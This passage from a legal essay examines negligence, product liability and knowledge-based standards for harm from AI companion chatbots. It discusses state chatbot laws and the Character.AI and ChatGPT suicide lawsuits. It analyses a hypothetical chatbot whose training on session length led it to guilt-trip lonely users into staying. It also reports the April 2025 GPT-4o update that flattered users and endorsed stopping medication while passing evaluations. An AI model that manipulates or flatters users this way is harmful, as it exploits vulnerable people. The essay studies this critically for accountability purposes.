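Negligence law lets injured people make a similar argument without an AI statute. They have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their harm. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American appeals court case about liability for a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

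Suppose that the developer of the companion chatbot could have stopped the guilt-inducing goodbyes by retraining the model and monitoring its farewells, at a cost of $3 million. The 400 people who were seriously harmed lost $50,000 each, or $20 million in total. The safeguard would have cost far less than the harm, so leaving it out was negligent. It would have paid for itself by preventing just 60 of the 400 injuries.

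That calculation uses knowledge that the developer didn't have. Before launch, a reasonable developer might have seen only a one-in-ten chance that training for longer sessions would produce this pattern. The expected loss would then have been $2 million, which is too little to justify a $3 million safeguard but enough to justify a day reading transcripts. If a third of goodbyes drew a guilt-inducing reply, a tester who read 20 of these exchanges would have had a 99.97% chance of seeing at least one such reply. Once the developer knew of the pattern, the expected loss would have risen towards $20 million, and reasonable care would have required the safeguard. The developer is therefore easier to criticise for not reading the transcripts than for not buying the safeguard.

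The tester would have found the technique but probably not the harm. If the risk of serious harm is one in 5,000 users, there is an 82% chance that nobody in a trial of 1,000 is seriously harmed. Before launch, the developer would have had to infer the risk of injury from the fact that the chatbot makes lonely people feel guilty for leaving. A reasonable developer can be expected to make that inference, although it relies on judgement rather than measurement.

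The developer might count lost revenue as part of the safeguard's cost, since shorter sessions could mean fewer subscriptions. Courts consider a product's usefulness to its users, and users lose very little when a chatbot lets them leave after they say goodnight. Revenue that depends on keeping people in a conversation they have decided to end seems a poor reason to let them be harmed.

### Likely for one user or likely for someone

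Whether harm was "reasonably likely" depends heavily on how many people one considers. If each user independently faces a one-in-5,000 risk of serious harm, the chance that at least one of *n* users is seriously harmed is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ.

| Users | Chance that at least one comes to serious harm | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 2 |
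| 2,000,000 | practically 100% | 400 |

People would not ordinarily call a 0.02% risk of serious harm to an individual user likely, but a chatbot with that risk is practically certain to seriously harm someone among 2 million users. Article 5(1)(a) refers to harm to a person or a "group of persons", which does not settle whether the risk to each user or the risk across all users matters. In paragraph 92 of its guidelines, the European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, which suggests that it has whole populations in mind.

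Both readings have problems. If only the risk to each individual user counts, a company could expose millions of people to a one-in-5,000 chance of serious harm without meeting the condition. If it is enough that someone will be harmed, nearly every popular product meets the condition. Among 2 million users of an exercise app, for example, someone will have a heart attack while following sensible advice.

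For the ban, the regulator would do better to measure how much more often users come to serious harm when the chatbot uses guilt than when it says a plain goodbye. That figure does not rise merely because the app becomes popular. The total number of users matters more for negligence, since it affects how much the developer should spend. Expected losses in the goodbye example are $10 per user, so a safeguard with a fixed cost of $3 million becomes worthwhile at 300,000 users. A start-up with 5,000 users would not have to buy it, but would still have to read some of its chatbot's farewells.

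When a system has many users, a regulator may also be able to prove harm even when individual victims cannot. Suppose that 4,000 of the 2 million users would have suffered the same kind of harm without the guilt, and that 4,400 did with it. Statistics could show that the chatbot harmed 400 people without identifying which ones. Each of the 4,400 could claim only about a 9% chance that the chatbot was responsible, and civil courts generally require more than 50%. Without further evidence about their own cases, they might all lose. A public authority that can act on behalf of users in general avoids this problem.

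### Defective products

Product liability focuses on the chatbot itself rather than the developer's conduct. American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe. The American Law Institute adopted the risk-utility test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998).

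The goodbye example is an easy case under the risk-utility test, because the alternative design is a chatbot that says goodnight. The case would be harder if the harm came from the chatbot's general warmth. Users may become dependent on a warm companion, but its warmth also comforts lonely people, and a colder design would take that comfort away from everyone. A court would have to weigh the harm to some users against the benefit to others, and a jury may not be well placed to do that.

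The risk-utility test treats identical chatbots alike, even if only one of the developers did any testing, because the result depends on what the chatbot does and what a better design would have done. But like negligence, the test counts only foreseeable risks, so liability under it is not fully strict.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, but not ordinary guilt. The directive could therefore help some of the 400 people, though not the many who only went to bed late.

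A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is intended for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The developer therefore could not escape liability by saying that nobody expected the chatbot to use guilt.

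Foreseeability also matters to the manufacturer's defence. A manufacturer is generally not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, which is stricter than asking whether a reasonable company would have looked for it. The developer would have little hope of using this defence, since reading 20 farewells would have revealed the appeals to guilt.

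Claimants also get help with evidence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. This would not be enough for someone whose only evidence was the 9% figure. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's words count as part of the product. According to the preamble, information is not a product, and a developer will probably argue that a farewell is information. But the complaint is about how the software behaves, not the accuracy of a text it contains.

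### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The same argument arose in the first major American lawsuit over a companion chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

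In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in it. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the replies were speech.

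Conway also let the negligence claim go ahead. In Florida, people who create a foreseeable risk of harm generally owe a duty of care to those they endanger, and Garcia did not have to show that the company wanted to hurt her son. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. This fits only loosely with the idea that effects-based standards succeed where intent-based ones fail, because the dismissed claim also requires outrageous conduct.

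The line between the app and its expressions is hard to apply to the goodbye example. The objectionable sentence looks like expression, but it is there because the developer rewarded session length, which is part of the app's design. A plaintiff would do better to challenge the training objective and the lack of any check on farewells than the words themselves.

Conway ruled at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective, whether the harm was foreseeable or whether the app caused the death. Causation would have been contested, since American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. The case shows that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that they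 can win at trial.

### California's "foreseeably capable" test

California's Assembly Bill 1064, written by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and passed by the legislature in September 2025, would have prohibited making a companion chatbot available to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. This conduct included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, and prioritising validation of the child's beliefs over factual accuracy or the child's safety. It also included optimising for engagement in a way that overrode these protections.

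The "not foreseeably capable" test would have applied without proof of intent and before anyone was harmed. But it contained no threshold of likelihood and no express defence for a company with good safeguards. A language model can produce an enormous range of replies, and a developer can foresee that some child, with enough persistence, will get a bad one. If read literally, the test might be impossible for any general-purpose chatbot to meet.

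Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025 for roughly this reason. He supported its goal, but wrote that restrictions this broad might unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors' use of such tools. He thought keeping young people away from AI would not prepare them to use it safely, which they needed to learn. The same day he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 243, which requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue.

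Supporters of the vetoed bill could reply that it covered only companion chatbots, and that a product made to befriend children should meet a high standard. A court might also have read "foreseeably capable" to mean what a chatbot could be expected to do with its safeguards working. That reading is plausible, but a company couldn't have been sure a court would adopt it. The European wording for intimate images addresses this problem more directly, because it requires the outcome to be reproducible and allows adequate safeguards as a defence.

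### Overreach and hindsight

Critics of foreseeability tests worry that companies will withdraw useful products in response, and there is some evidence for this. In late 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Whether this was overreach depends on how much one thinks those conversations were worth to teenagers, and people who blame the app for a child's death will regard the withdrawal as overdue. An effect test is least likely to overreach when a safer version of the same product exists, as with the companion chatbot, whose developer could have removed the guilt-tripping and kept everything else.

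Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. Any developer could have foreseen that "some users will suffer", but nobody could have foreseen a particular sentence sent to a particular man on the night he lost his job. Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. For the goodbyes, a sensible description would be that a chatbot trained for longer sessions may pressure dependent users not to leave, and that some of them will become ill as a result.

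Even when events are described fairly, people who know the outcome tend to think it was predictable. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and 24% said it should. Others saw similar evidence but also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Telling participants to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

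A jury that has just heard about 400 injured people will probably have the same difficulty. One remedy is to rely on evidence from before the launch, such as published research, competitors' tests and the developer's own risk assessment. Another is to act before anyone is hurt. A regulator that applies Article 5(1)(a) to a new chatbot then has no injuries to look back on and must judge from the chatbot's behaviour and the available science. But investigations often begin with a complaint from someone already harmed.

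Under this approach, a system's launch date matters a great deal. In 2022, a developer could have reasonably argued that few people had considered how companion chatbots respond to goodbyes. That argument became much weaker after De Freitas and colleagues published their audit in 2025. Any developer that now trains a companion chatbot to prolong sessions can read about guilt-inducing farewells before releasing it.

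## Judging a company by what it knew

A developer that receives 200 complaints that its chatbot's farewells make users feel guilty, and changes nothing, is more to blame than one that has received none, even if the two chatbots are identical. Neither developer wanted to make anyone feel guilty, but the first let the problem continue when it could have stopped it. A rule can use knowledge in place of intent by holding companies responsible for harmful behaviour they knew about, or should have known about, and did not correct.

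Knowledge is often easier to prove than purpose, because records can show when a complaint arrived and who received a test report. Judging a company by what it knew also fits the way courts already work. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer or impute intent to allocate responsibility, and that legal intent has never been a simple report on someone's inner state.

### What the company has to know

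The developer in the goodbye example might know only that chatbots trained to prolong sessions can become manipulative. It might know that its own chatbot answers goodbyes with guilt-inducing messages. Or it might know that one particular user, a widower who has mentioned suicide, received one of these messages last night.

For most rules, the sensible requirement is that the company knew about the behaviour. That knowledge is specific enough for the company to act on, and it doesn't depend on staff reading private messages. If knowing about the general risk were enough, nearly every AI company would be liable, since they all know that models sometimes flatter or mislead people. Hardly any would be liable if they had to know about the widower, because employees don't read most conversations.

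A company deserves blame when it knows of a harmful effect and does too little about it. This is why California's dark-pattern regulation refers to a business that knows of an effect and does not remedy it. A careful developer that measures its chatbot may know that one farewell in 10,000 still contains a guilt-inducing line after several attempts to remove such lines. It would be unreasonable to treat that developer like one that knew about the lines and left them alone.

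A company's software can detect something that no employee ever sees. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Even if that is true, it is unclear whether OpenAI "knew" in the legal sense, since perhaps nobody read the flags. It seems fair to treat a company as knowing what its detectors find, at least once it has had time to respond. But that rule would also give companies a reason not to install detectors.

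### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case about trading software, clearly defines actual and constructive knowledge. A party has actual knowledge if it was aware of the fact. Since people seldom admit this, judges usually infer it from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have known in the same situation. For constructive knowledge, as under the FTC Act's penalty rule, it is enough that a reasonable person in the party's position would have known.

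Wilful blindness means deliberately ignoring the obvious, and the court treats it as actual knowledge. Lawyers also call it Nelsonian knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to withdraw.

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court set a demanding test for wilful blindness: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A Hong Kong company had copied a French competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. A manager who suspects that his chatbot's farewells are manipulative, and cancels a review of them for that reason, would also meet this test. One who never thinks about farewells would not, however careless he is, although constructive knowledge can cover both managers.

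Constructive knowledge overlaps with foreseeability, but it concerns existing facts that the company could have found, such as transcripts on its servers or complaints in its inbox. It tends to grow after launch as this evidence accumulates.

### Knowledge spread across employees and companies

Suppose an engineer at the companion app's developer knows that training rewarded long sessions. An analyst knows that some farewells add six minutes to a session but hasn't read them. A customer-service agent has read complaints about guilt and thinks they concern a few odd conversations. Together they know everything a court would want proved, but none of them knows all of it.

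In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The court reasoned that corporations divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability by doing so.

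Other courts have been more reluctant. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a different federal appeals court refused to combine the knowledge of innocent employees to show that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims to the government. That seems right where "knowingly" is meant to identify dishonesty, because employees who each know something harmless have not deceived anyone. The reasoning is less persuasive for a rule about correcting dangerous products. A company decides who reads complaints and whether those people talk to the engineers, so it is fair to hold the company responsible if they don't.

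When one company trains the model and another runs the app, combining what the two companies know is harder to justify. The deployer receives the complaints, while the developer knows what training rewarded. Treating each as knowing what the other knows would be unfair, since neither controls the other's staff. A court can instead consider what each should have found out. A reasonable deployer that receives complaints about guilt-laden farewells would read some of those messages and report them to the developer. A reasonable developer would ask deployers for such reports, and after receiving one it would have actual knowledge of the problem.

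### When the programmer's knowledge counts

*Quoine* concerns the gap between when someone writes a program and when the program does something surprising. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, traded there using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. The software normally set prices based on other orders on the exchange. In case there were too few, Boonen programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

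In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. This left few offers to trade ether on its platform. On 19 April its system wrongly flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

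Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it, or should have known. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 by four votes to one. The majority found that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work rather than about the terms of the trades. That was nearly enough to decide the case, but the majority also considered whose knowledge would have mattered if the mistake had been about the terms.

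Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. Such a program does what its programmer told it to, so the court looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trade. If Boonen had learned on 18 April of the fault at the exchange and left his program running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted.

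B2C2 could also have lost even if Boonen had not foreseen the particular accident. Menon would have found against the firm if Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and had set it to exploit such people. But the trial judge had accepted that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm in unusual markets. Menon wrote that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of this mistake in advance.

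At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought the email came too late to prove knowledge and showed the surprise of someone who had not planned to exploit a mistake. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, considered it the key document in the case because it showed that anyone who saw the trades would realise at once that something had gone badly wrong.

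Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. He objected that the majority left out the circumstances of the trade, which judges normally treat as central, simply because the parties used computers. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. On his approach Quoine could have undone the trades, partly because nobody suggested that this would have harmed B2C2 or anyone else.

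The majority's approach fits language models poorly because a developer doesn't write a chatbot's replies and may not have thought about farewells at all during training. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence. But the majority's time window suits chatbots well. B2C2's trades were over before anyone woke up, whereas a companion chatbot says goodnight to thousands of people every evening, so what the developer learns one day counts in judging the farewells that follow.

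Mance's approach would be a harsh basis for punishment, because it treats a company as knowing what it would have known if it had been watching. It makes more sense where the remedy is to give back a windfall. A court could reasonably order the companion app's developer to refund subscription fees that users kept paying out of guilt, even for a period when nobody at the company could have known this was happening.

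### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The fullest record of the decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It is the company's own account, so it may favour OpenAI, though it includes several damaging admissions.

OpenAI knew about the general risk before the release. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The update introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded afterwards that such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

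It is harder to establish whether OpenAI knew that this particular model was sycophantic. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But neither test was designed to detect sycophancy, and the A/B result should not have reassured anyone on that point, because people often enjoy flattery.

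OpenAI's expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold the update back. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

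On this account, OpenAI didn't have actual knowledge of the behaviour at launch. It doesn't look wilfully blind either, since its staff tested the model in several ways and there is no sign that anyone avoided finding out. The case for constructive knowledge is much stronger. A company would be expected to test for a behaviour if it had discussed the risk, told its models to avoid the behaviour and added a reward that might encourage it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its pre-release checks.

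The testers' remarks are weaker evidence than they now appear. Testers probably find something slightly off in many updates that turn out fine, and hindsight makes the one accurate warning stand out. The missing test is less affected by hindsight, because OpenAI could have noticed before launch that it wasn't measuring something it had told its models not to do.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. One user shared a reply in which the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI has acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company spent two days monitoring feedback and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that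 night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A rule requiring actual knowledge would therefore have applied to OpenAI from about Sunday, when it was already correcting the problem. A constructive-knowledge rule would also have held it responsible for the release itself. The three-day difference is significant because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

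OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. If OpenAI skipped those steps and released another flattering model, it would be much harder for the company to claim that it could not have known.

### Knowing that a user is a child

Legislators writing laws on companion chatbots have had to choose among these standards, mostly for whether the operator knew that a user was a minor. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, used actual knowledge. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, an operator had special duties only "for a user that the operator knows is a minor". The operator had to tell those users that the chatbot was artificial, suggest a break at least every three hours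 and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The duty to have a protocol on suicidal content applied to all users, so it didn't depend on the operator knowing a user's age.

If special duties apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, an operator that never asks users their age will have few such duties. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, and most of those with stronger protections for minors apply them when an operator knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. Oregon's law says "knows or has reason to believe", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A user who keeps mentioning her eighth-grade homework would give an operator reason to believe she is a minor.

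| Law | When the special duties apply | Position of an operator that never checks ages |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | The operator knows that the user is a minor | Avoids most of them |
| Oregon | The operator knows or has reason to believe it | Has the duties if the signs are clear |
| Colorado | The operator must also use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age | Breaks the law by not checking |
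| California SB 1119 (2026) | The operator must determine users' ages or protect all of them as children | Must treat every adult as a child |

Georgia also requires operators to estimate ages, but only in proportion to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. Connecticut's law focuses on the chatbot, barring companies from offering one to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This resembles the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, proposed criminal fines for companies that offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it may solicit minors for sexual conduct.

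California replaced its standard within a year. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine and which OpenAI publicly supported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law removes the duties that depended on knowing a user was a minor. An operator must now either determine ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children, which include a default limit of two hours a day. An operator that chooses the second option may relax those settings only for a user it has actual knowledge is not a child. Operators used to be free of certain duties when they did not know a user was a minor, but now they must give the children's protections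 to users whose ages they have not determined.

Under another California statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act, app developers must request a signal of the user's age range from the operating system or app store. According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a developer that receives the signal is deemed to have actual knowledge of that age range "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal". The law therefore settles in advance the kind of dispute over a company's knowledge that the flags on Raine's messages could cause, but only for age.

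Legislators can also grade penalties by what a company knew. Newsom signed a separate law on addictive social media features the same day. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* lists the law's maximum penalties as $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing violation and $25,000 for a negligent one.

### The incentive not to look

The most serious objection to judging companies by what they knew is that it rewards the ones that avoid finding out. A company that tests its chatbot creates evidence against itself, when it could have skipped the tests and said it had no idea. Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as the publisher of a defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A competitor that left its forums alone had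 won a similar case in 1991. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, partly so that services would not be punished for moderating.

The goodbye example shows how strong the incentive can be. Before launch, there is a one-in-ten chance of guilt-inducing farewells, which would cost $3 million to correct and cause $20 million of harm if they stay. If only actual knowledge counts, reading the transcripts has an expected cost of $300,000, because the developer might find something it has to fix, while not reading them costs nothing until complaints arrive.

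Constructive knowledge reverses this. A reasonable developer would have read some farewells, so one that didn't would still be liable for the harm, at an expected cost of $2 million. Looking would cost $300,000, so it is cheaper as long as the developer expects to pay for more than 15% of the harm it causes. In practice, the developer may expect to pay for less than that, because many victims never sue and others can't prove that the chatbot made them ill.

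Constructive knowledge also depends on what a reasonable company would have checked. If nobody in an industry tests for manipulation, a company can argue that its failure to test was normal. Judge Learned Hand rejected this kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Judges can also reject it in chatbot cases, but this is easier when researchers or regulators have already described the test.

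Legislators can avoid the problem by requiring companies to look for risks. Under Adam's Law, an operator that admits children must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed companion chatbot before releasing it and document how it has reduced them. Tobey and colleagues report that under rules proposed in August 2026, Colorado's attorney general would consider how well a company had tested and monitored its chatbot and corrected problems when deciding whether its safeguards were reasonable. The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 likewise thought developers should test for sycophantic replies.

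A duty to test is useful only if the tests cover the relevant behaviour. OpenAI tested GPT-4o extensively, and the results looked good because the tests measured other things. A company that only had to "test for risks" could choose tests it expected to pass. Independent audits help with this, and Biometric Update reports that Adam's Law is the first in the United States to require them for child safety. A rule could also help by specifying some behaviours to test for, such as how a chatbot responds when people try to leave.

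If outsiders can report incidents, a company can't avoid learning about problems by declining to test for them. The March 2026 version of Senate Bill 1119 would have required operators to let third parties report incidents and see other people's reports, and would have required the attorney general to collect complaints. A company would struggle to deny knowing about a problem that anyone could read about. However, people report only the problems they recognise, and someone who stays up because a chatbot made her feel guilty may think she was just being kind.

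Official figures can also mislead. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* requires operators to report, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A low number might mean that few users were in crisis, or that the chatbot failed to detect those who were.

A legislature can also reward companies that look for violations, as Texas does with its defence for violations found through testing. Such a defence should require prompt correction, or a company could find a violation, leave it uncorrected and still use the defence.

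### The goodbyes before and after the first complaints

At launch, nobody at the companion app's developer has read the farewells, so the developer has no actual knowledge of the guilt. It isn't wilfully blind either, because that would require someone to have suspected a problem and avoided checking. If it launches today, though, it has constructive knowledge, because the published research would have prompted a reasonable developer to read some transcripts.

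A month later, a user writes to customer service that the chatbot made her feel terrible for going to bed. One such complaint among thousands about billing doesn't prove that managers knew of a pattern. But it gives a reasonable company enough reason to read a sample of farewells, which would show within a day whether there is one. If the customer service agent passes the complaint on and a manager suspects a pattern but tells the analysts not to look, he is wilfully blind. If the analysts look and report that making users feel guilty adds six minutes to sessions, the company has actual knowledge of the behaviour.

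The developer may still not know that anyone has been seriously harmed. The complaint was about a bad evening, and the 400 injuries are scattered among 2 million users. A rule that required knowledge of the injuries would let the developer continue until someone connected them to the app, which might take years. A company that knows its chatbot pressures lonely people into staying should have to correct it, even if a court reserves the highest penalties for a company that also knew people were becoming ill.

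Suppose the 400 injuries are spread evenly over the first year, or about 33 a month. If the developer ignores the complaint, about 367 people are harmed after it had reason to investigate. If it removes the lines within a few days, as OpenAI did with its update, it would not be at fault under a rule based on actual knowledge, even though about 33 people were harmed in the first month. It would be responsible for those injuries only under a rule based on constructive knowledge or a duty to test before launch.

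## Inferring aims from a system's behaviour

Courts could keep intent but define it by what a system does and how its actions lead to results. An assessor would then look for as-if intent, a pattern of behaviour best explained as the pursuit of an outcome, without making any claim about inner experience. People already talk this way about chess programs. Someone who thinks a program is trying to trap her queen can often predict its next few moves, whether or not the program has a mind. Klenk's view that manipulation depends on function rather than intention is similar, but most of the proposals below come from computer science and are precise enough to use in calculations.

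### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In 2023, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Hal Ashton and David Krueger broke down manipulation by AI systems into four factors: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. In an early version of their paper, they combined the first three into a definition, under which a system was manipulative if it acted "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly. In the final version, they discuss the problems with including or leaving out each factor and don't propose a single definition.

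*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) applied the early definition to a draft of the act. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. The companion chatbot in the goodbye example has this incentive because its training rewarded long sessions.

Intent, the second factor, separates a systematic pattern from a fluke. A model that tries replies at random during training might produce one guilt-inducing farewell by chance, and it would be odd to call that manipulation even if the reply scored well. Franklin and colleagues describe a test with four conditions. The system must have had other actions available, be able to recognise the outcome, predict that its action will lead to that outcome, and benefit from it. The chatbot could have said goodnight, and it benefits in the sense that longer sessions raised its score. It is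 much harder to establish whether the chatbot predicts that people will stay.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Like Klenk, Franklin and colleagues point to guilt trips as a reason not to rely too heavily on covertness. Yet the test they recommend for "purposefully manipulative" techniques requires the action to be highly covert, so taken literally, it might not cover guilt trips.

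Harm is difficult to assess because the assessor has to estimate how the user would have fared without the system. A user who has become more withdrawn after a year with a companion app might have been worse off without it, or might have spent those evenings with friends. But if the assessor leaves out harm and looks only for an incentive to change users' beliefs, a program that teaches mathematics would also count as manipulative, even though its users want it to change what they believe.

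### A counterfactual test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that the phrase "as if it were pursuing an incentive" is intuitive but vague. They offer a more exact test, developed from one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Under their test, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have suited the agent just as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

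In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire. He therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will reach it.

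In symbols, let *a* be the action the agent took, *b* an alternative, *U* the agent's score and E the expected value. The agent intends the outcomes in a set *O* if

E[*U* after *a*] ≤ E[*U* after *b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it]

and no smaller part of *O* satisfies the same condition. The set *O* can contain several outcomes because people can act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look generous and to pay less tax, and any one of these alone would be worth the money. Guaranteeing one or two of them still leaves her with reason to donate, so *O* has to contain all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but the condition holds without it, so the second requirement keeps it out of *O* and she doesn't intend to receive it.

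### What the chatbot intends by its goodbye

Suppose the chatbot's score is the length of the session, and the alternative to the guilt-inducing line is a plain goodbye. Sessions average 26 minutes with the line and 20 without it. The test then gives these results.

| What is guaranteed | Session after a plain goodbye | Session after the guilt-inducing line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 minutes | 26 minutes | The chatbot prefers the line |
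| A session of 26 minutes | 26 minutes | 26 minutes | It intends the longer session |
| The user's guilt at leaving | 26 minutes | 26 minutes | It intends the guilt |
| The user's distress after she logs off | 20 minutes | 26 minutes | The distress is a side effect |

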